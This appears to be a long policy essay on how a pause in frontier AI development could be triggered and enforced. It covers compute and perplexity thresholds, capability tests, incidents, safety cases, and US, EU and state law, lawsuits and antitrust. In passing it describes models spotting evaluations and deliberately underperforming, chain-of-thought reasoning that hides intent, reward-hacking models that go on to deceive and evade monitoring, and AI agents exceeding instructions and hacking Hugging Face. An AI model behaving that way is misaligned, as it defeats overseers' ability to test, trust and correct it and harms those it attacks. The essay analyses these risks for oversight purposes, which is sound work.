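A majority decision to delay can still be unfair. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy younger people have less to lose by waiting. If the healthy always decide, they might choose delay every time, and each generation would grow old under a rule it had once supported. But removing the values condition would leave the power to decide for others with the first company or government able to build superintelligence, which would not have to ask anyone.

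## Can the trigger be measured?

A pause is harder to abuse if it starts when a number that anyone can check crosses a threshold. The proposals rely on five kinds of trigger, each with a serious flaw: the compute used to train a model, its score on tests of dangerous abilities, its skill at predicting text, incidents in which a model does harm, and experts' judgement of a safety case.

| Trigger | Accuracy as a sign of danger | Ease of checking | Ease of gaming |
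|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, and worse as algorithms improve | High | Moderate: stay just under the limit and use better algorithms |
| Tested capability | High for dangers that testers think of | Moderate: testers need access to the model | Moderate, and the model itself may hold back |
| Text prediction | Good for pretraining, but misses later training | Moderate: testers need shared, secret text | High without skilled auditors |
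| Incidents | High, but late | Low unless companies disclose them | High: a company can avoid looking |
| Safety case | As good as the experts | Low | High: the developer writes the argument |

The measures regulators can obtain earliest are mostly the worst guides to danger. Regulators can estimate compute before a training run starts, whereas incidents happen only once a model can do harm.

### Training compute

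A widely used rule estimates the compute of a training run from two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Correcting the model afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

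6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. If the developer used 10,000 chips and each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would have taken about 35 days. A developer who reported a much smaller run would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of that time.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) chose compute as the trigger for a worldwide "pause button". They considered adding memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which also affect what a cluster can train, but judged these too complex and variable for a clear trigger. They grant that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk. But it works even for dangers that nobody has thought of, because an inspector can count operations without knowing what a model might do.

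Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling, and the model above exceeds that by a fifth. Cutting its training data to 16 trillion tokens would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and probably make the model only slightly worse. The formula covers only pretraining, so a rule has to count the compute for reinforcement learning separately.

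Better algorithms weaken a compute cap more than this sort of trimming does. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to one-eighth in two years. Matching a model that takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP today would then take 1.5 × 10^24, far below a cap of 10^25. To keep blocking models of the same ability, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10^24.

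That estimate came from models built up to 2023, before AI did much AI research. If AI's help doubled the pace, the requirement would halve every four months and fall 64-fold in two years. A cap that regulators revised once a year would be out of date for most of the year.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly revise the compute cap, using broad tests of capability. When a model matched the previous best with less compute, the panel would lower the cap. Epoch AI, a research group, already does a similar calculation. It combines benchmark scores into one index of capability, then estimates how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Having the panel revise the cap makes it depend on capability tests, which a compute cap was supposed to avoid. But the task is easier here, because the tests only have to track general ability,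 not detect a particular danger.

### Predicting the next token

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that takes account of better algorithms as well as more compute. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A tester takes text the model has not seen and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model reads "I really like" and the tester looks up its probability for "chocolate". Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

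perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)]

Here *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to a correct token. If every *p* is 1/8, the average negative logarithm is ln 8, or about 2.08, and the perplexity is the exponential of that, which is 8. The model is then as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the average negative logarithm itself, called log-perplexity or, for a model fresh from pretraining, pretraining loss.

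In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a very good predictor of text, so progress in prediction is a natural thing to track. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

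He published OpenAI's own scores, which companies rarely share. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, which means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 45%.

OpenAI tested 13 models on unseen code from its own codebase, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best existing score, but at the new rate they would reach it in about four months.

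The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this curve comes from how OpenAI measured its models. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better than they are in a test on code.

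Comparing companies' models is harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 500 tokens and the other into 1,000, the models' log-perplexities are 2 and 1, respectively. Testers can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need text that no company had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a competent third party could build such a test fairly easily.

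### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and a reply to Pachocki's article. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the article a valuable contribution and wanted to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One is that pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reported the scores that Kaplan gave OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The matching losses come from a Chinese technology column, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

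| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The pattern in the table is not unusual. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

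Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as able. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could be extremely capable. A milder version would be harder to notice. If one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of e^−100, they add 0.1 to its log-perplexity, which is roughly half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's newest models.

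Auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would stay unclear. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons, which would make its score on the old measure get worse.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

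Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* helps estimate how much progress would get around the limit. He studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its log-perplexity and release date. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The plausible range for that share is 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text, which weakens Ord's objection about code.

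If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure about, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could easily be smaller, since companies under a cap would put much more effort into reinforcement learning than they did in the period he studied. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

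They still favour the proposal, because it would slow the development of capabilities and companies could improve a first standard later. That seems right, provided an outside body does the measuring. Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would combine these with Amodei's waiting period. Each addition closes a gap, but none is as simple as perplexity, which was attractive for that reason.

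### Tests of dangerous abilities

A capability test can come closer to measuring the harm that people worry about. If they fear that a model will break into banks, testers can have it try to break into a mock bank. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the main trigger because the tests miss unknown ways of failing. Aircraft inspectors know from a long record of accidents what tends to go wrong, but advanced AI has no comparable record.

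Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately. A pause set to begin at 95% would therefore never happen. A 90% threshold would have triggered a pause at GPT-4.1, but a far more dangerous successor could get much the same score.

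A newer difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, while capability tests examine what it can do.

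A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaves better as a result, but frequent suspicion leaves testers with very few unsuspecting trials for comparison. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 trials. If it suspected nothing, testers could be 95% confident that it would misbehave less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. If it suspected a test in 960 of the trials, only the other 40 show how it acts when it thinks the stakes are real, and they can only rule out a rate above about 7%. Even that is optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without putting the thought into words.

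The danger with a threshold on abilities is that a model fails on purpose. In the invented law with the mock bank, a model that could break in eight times out of ten might break in only four times to avoid the pause. Testers can first train the model to do its best on similar tasks. They can also set the threshold below the level they fear, at two break-ins for example, though that would also stop some harmless models.

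Success in a test is therefore much better evidence than failure. A model that breaks into the bank five times can do it, whatever it believed at the time, but one that breaks in only twice may lack the skill or may be hiding it. Capability tests can justify starting a pause, but on their own they are a weak reason to decide against one.

### Incidents

If an AI has already attacked a real company, there is no doubt that it can behave that way outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models did so in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. An incident can also expose a danger that no tester had thought to look for. But by then someone has already been harmed, and for the catastrophes that most worry advocates of a pause, the first incident could leave no chance to respond.

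A count of incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose the agents at each of two companies exceed their instructions twenty times a month. One company monitors its agents closely and finds eighteen cases, while the other finds two. A rule that started a pause at five incidents would stop only the first company, so companies would soon learn to monitor less.

Amodei's proposed law would make companies disclose serious incidents but wouldn't make them look for any. An incident trigger would need a minimum standard of monitoring for all companies, and outside evaluators to check that they met it. It would also need a scale of severity, because a simple count would give equal weight to OpenAI's agents reposting public information from a government website and breaking into another company's systems.

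### Safety cases or a cap on research

A safety case can use all of this evidence, including a model's test results, the security around it and its record in use. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to build safety cases step by step for more capable AIs. He would turn voluntary promises such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Amodei prefers to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, which also requires somebody to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

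The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can make that judgement well yet. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block particular models are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The developer writes the safety case, knows more about the model than the reviewers do, and loses money if they reject it. Larsen and colleagues consider even perplexity harder to game than a safety case, because it is a concrete number.

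They also think it makes sense to slow down now rather than wait for a verdict on each model, because work on alignment, security against theft and society's readiness for recursive self-improvement are all inadequate already. The group therefore prefers its cap on research computing power. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 of them to make AI more capable, and the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used, but not predict what the next model might do.

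Pachocki's essay contains a good answer to this proposal, though he was not responding to it. He observes that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with progress in general. Under the cap, people would therefore argue about what a research project is for instead of whether a model is safe. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made early AI assistants both better behaved and far more useful. If it had counted towards the 15%, the cap would have held back an important safety technique. If it had not, companies could relabel much of their ordinary research as safety work.

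A cap also applies equally whether the next model is harmless or lethal, so it offers no guidance on when to loosen it. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that progress could spike when the cap ended, because companies could move their chips back to capability research.

The cap is still the better tool for a government that has already decided to slow down, because inspectors can sort most computing jobs more reliably than they can judge a safety case for a system unlike any before it. But the cap can't fully replace the safety case, because someone must eventually decide whether a more capable model is safe enough to build, and the share of chips spent on research doesn't help answer that. Lifland himself supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. He expects huge problems with this, but trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

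### What would show that an AI fails a values condition?

Testers need evidence about the model to judge an AI's own values. Pachocki's essay draws a useful distinction between goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to achieve the goal it is given. Value alignment means that it holds to high-level principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. An AI that faithfully helped a dictator could have goal alignment without value alignment.

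Developers publish such principles in documents they call a "spec" or a "constitution", so testers could check a model against them. They could write 500 situations, such as a request to hide a medicine's side effects from patients, in which the principles clearly favour one response. They would run the model in each and count the breaches. A regulator might start a pause if the model broke a principle in more than 1% of the situations.

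The design has a weakness in its grading. According to Pachocki, another AI usually evaluates whether a model's actions during training are consistent with the published principles, and the model is rewarded accordingly. If testers use a similar AI to grade the exam, it may reward the same mistakes that training rewarded. Human graders from outside the company would be slower but less likely to miss the same mistakes.

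Coverage is a harder problem, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), but they took other actions that went against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings. Just before the attack, they might have scored perfectly on a test of whether they would deceive a human employee.

According to 极客慢生活, Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations their training had not covered. Testers could miss this connection if they checked a model's programming separately from whether it follows the published principles.

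Even a perfect score would not prove that the model holds the values. It might have learned rules that happen to fit these 500 situations, or it might behave well because it expects someone to be watching. Pachocki wants future AIs to keep human values "regardless of whether they believe they're under human supervision", and a test that the model recognises as a test cannot establish that.

Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and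 they can solve more problems without writing any. He also warns that a model trained hard enough on difficult goals may learn to use good-sounding thoughts to serve those goals, so that its written reasoning would look principled even though its actions didn't follow those principles.

Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with tools that examine a model's internal activity. For now, the most convincing evidence of failure would be a model consistently protecting users' interests when it thought its developer was watching and sacrificing them when it thought nobody was. Testers would then have good grounds to stop its development. Finding no such difference would be weaker evidence of success, because the model might have suspected that it was being watched.

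A values condition therefore works better as a reason to stop development than as a certificate that lets it proceed. Even a reliable certificate would only show that a model followed its developer's principles. A company could publish a principle that its AI must always favour the company over the public, and the AI could pass every test by obeying it.

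## What could make a company stop?

A trigger has no effect unless someone can act on it. No US federal statute expressly authorizes officials to halt the training of a dangerous AI model, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily in 2026. The European Union can order a model off its market, some US states can fine a company that breaks its own safety rules, and a judge could in principle go further than either. Congress is considering stronger powers but has not granted them.

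### What existing laws allow

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest written power. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of them. The European Commission may evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and may tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93). Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that refuses, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

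These powers cover release but not training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Officials may therefore hear about a training run months before it ends, but the Act gives them no express power to stop it.

The exclusion may already matter. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a lawyer could argue that the test was part of development.

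California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not give anyone the power to halt training or release. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

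A company can violate California law by failing to follow its own framework, so if the framework promised to stop training at some threshold, breaking that promise would be illegal. But a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could drop the promise before it became hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

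New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own tripwire, but auditors cannot order the company to stop.

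The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for falling fully under California's law, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. The European maximum of 3% equals about eleven days' revenue. A company that expected to lose more than the fine by withdrawing a model might prefer to pay, though it would also have to consider its reputation and the chance of further penalties.

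The US government has other ways to put pressure on companies, but they are harder to see. In June 2026, it used export control law to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks. That month, President Trump also issued Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's AI framework as a "de facto" licensing system for models. The government has not released the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. A company could hardly plan around such a rule, and the public could not tell whether officials were applying it fairly.

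### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of checks that each company promised:

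1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until the administration's AI task force met the companies in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

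The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Its pledges are voluntary, so a company that changes its mind can abandon them, although Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, a company that breached the accord would mainly risk embarrassment. If it had advertised safeguards that it did not have, it might also face the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

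The accord also contains no commitment to pause. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to get online. The company has promised to fix the problem, but it can keep training while it does so. The four layers could still be useful to a future law, because an incident can trigger a pause only if someone detects and reports it.

### Evaluators inside the company

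In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators from groups such as METR in AI companies so that outsiders could see more than an auditor would. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

Such a team could confirm that a pause was real. When OpenAI said in September that it had stopped training its latest models, outsiders mostly had to trust the claim. An evaluator with access to records of what each group of chips was doing could have verified it within a day. Evaluators could also watch for a company that kept training during a pause but called it testing.

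Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals on the day he made them. Agreeing in public is easier than giving access to a training system, and the accord their companies signed two weeks later calls only for an auditor to assess the controls.

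Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but their agency can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such authority over Anthropic, so its main leverage is the freedom to tell the public or a regulator what it has seen. If a contract let the company veto publication, the evaluators would be little more than consultants. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but the company alone should not decide what stays secret.

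An evaluator who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. Under the accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor. If all frontier companies paid a levy to a public body that assigned the evaluators, the evaluators would have less incentive to please any one company.

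Even supervisors with legal powers may fail to act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Proposals for a federal blocking power differ most in how early the government could step in. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

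In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a broader bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the senators had still not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

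*Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) explains that under Anthropic's own bill, the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* gives the casualty threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which would be easier to reach. California already uses almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

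In a passage from his November essay that Lifland quotes, Amodei wrote that a government power to block releases should also cover "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would decide | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
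| Bipartisan bill, July | AI systems, by ordering a shutdown | Department of Homeland Security | Capable of catastrophic harm |
| Senate draft, September | Release | Government, with a challenge in federal court | Judged unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Release | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's essay, November | Release, internal use and training | Government, through a defined process | Unacceptable risk to the public |

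Control over releases alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. As companies use their best models to build the next ones, more of the danger will arise before release. Of the four versions, only Amodei's clearly covers a pause in training.

The test matters almost as much. Neely expects disputes over the definitions, the burden of proof and the word "imminent". Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model would help somebody kill thousands of people within two years. The expected number of deaths is far above 50, but a judge might well decide that the harm is not imminent. A test of "unacceptable risk" would cover this case, but it would also give officials more discretion. A statute could narrow that discretion by listing the evidence that justifies a temporary halt, requiring published reasons and giving the company a hearing within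 a few weeks. It should also specify what the company must show to resume.

Neely gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that courts could enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

A weak federal law could leave governments with less power than they have now. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House draft from June that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states from regulating model development for three years. If Congress passed that draft without a blocking power, no state could add one until the three years were up.

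Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats then take control of both houses, which makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### Asking a judge to halt development

Courts can already order a company to stop doing something unlawful, and a company that defies the order is in contempt. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to order the companies to stop developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

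The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint lists five: recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence or human-level AI, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The complaint also argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the community. No court had ruled by mid-November.

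To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits may meet the requirement. Their claim about hacking also looks fairly strong, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the incidents did happen.

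A court order halting all frontier development would be much harder to win. No statute forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that research that has not yet hurt anyone is a nuisance. Their best evidence is statements by the companies' leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI goes "really, really badly". But a judge who accepted that figure would also have to weigh the benefits Amodei expects, and might think Congress should decide. A narrower order seems more plausible, such as one barring companies from running cyberattack tests on systems with internet access.

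State governments have asked for narrower orders than the nonprofits have. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

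That last request is a full conditional pause, with a restriction, a release condition and a judge to enforce both. The judge would have to decide what "human values" means and what evidence of alignment is enough, questions AI researchers cannot agree on. The pause would bind only OpenAI. The company replied to Florida that rules should apply to the whole industry, which is self-serving but correct if the aim is to stop the technology from advancing.

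### Why rivals may not be free to agree on a pause

Companies could try to solve that problem by agreeing to stop together, but American competition law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal regardless of its benefits. A promise by the leading AI companies not to build better models for six months looks a lot like such an agreement. Convicted companies face heavy fines, executives can go to prison, and customers who sue successfully collect three times their losses.

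Good intentions are a poor defence in American antitrust law. An engineering society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Earlier, in 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would have a much better motive than the carmakers, but under the ruling against the engineers that motive might not protect them.

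On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would reduce the value of a paid subscription. The main evidence, Huamani reports, is that the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's first essay within a day. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation.

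The suit looks weak because the leaders praised a plan without agreeing on any limit or date. A real pause agreement would need both, which would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case. The lawsuit may therefore discourage the detailed commitments that would make a joint pause enforceable.

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls it a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let companies discuss prices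 or shut out newcomers in the name of safety.

Companies may need less antitrust relief than they are asking for. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a competition lawyer argues that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing incident reports or developing common tests should usually be legally safe, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm. An agreement on how fast to improve models is the difficult case. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but subscribers could still sue.

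The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. A pause agreement on this model could have a fixed term, a published trigger and officials present at every meeting. But the president would have to support the agreement and find that AI posed a direct threat to national defence.

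Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the pause itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible if a company expects Congress to take years and wants permission to coordinate in the meantime. Ferguson's doubts matter especially because his agency enforces competition law and he is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines with the same companies.

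## Could rival states hold each other to a pause?

A law that halted frontier training in the United States would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but nobody else did, a company elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer halt would require rival governments to restrain themselves and to believe that the others were doing the same.

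### Which game are the two countries playing?

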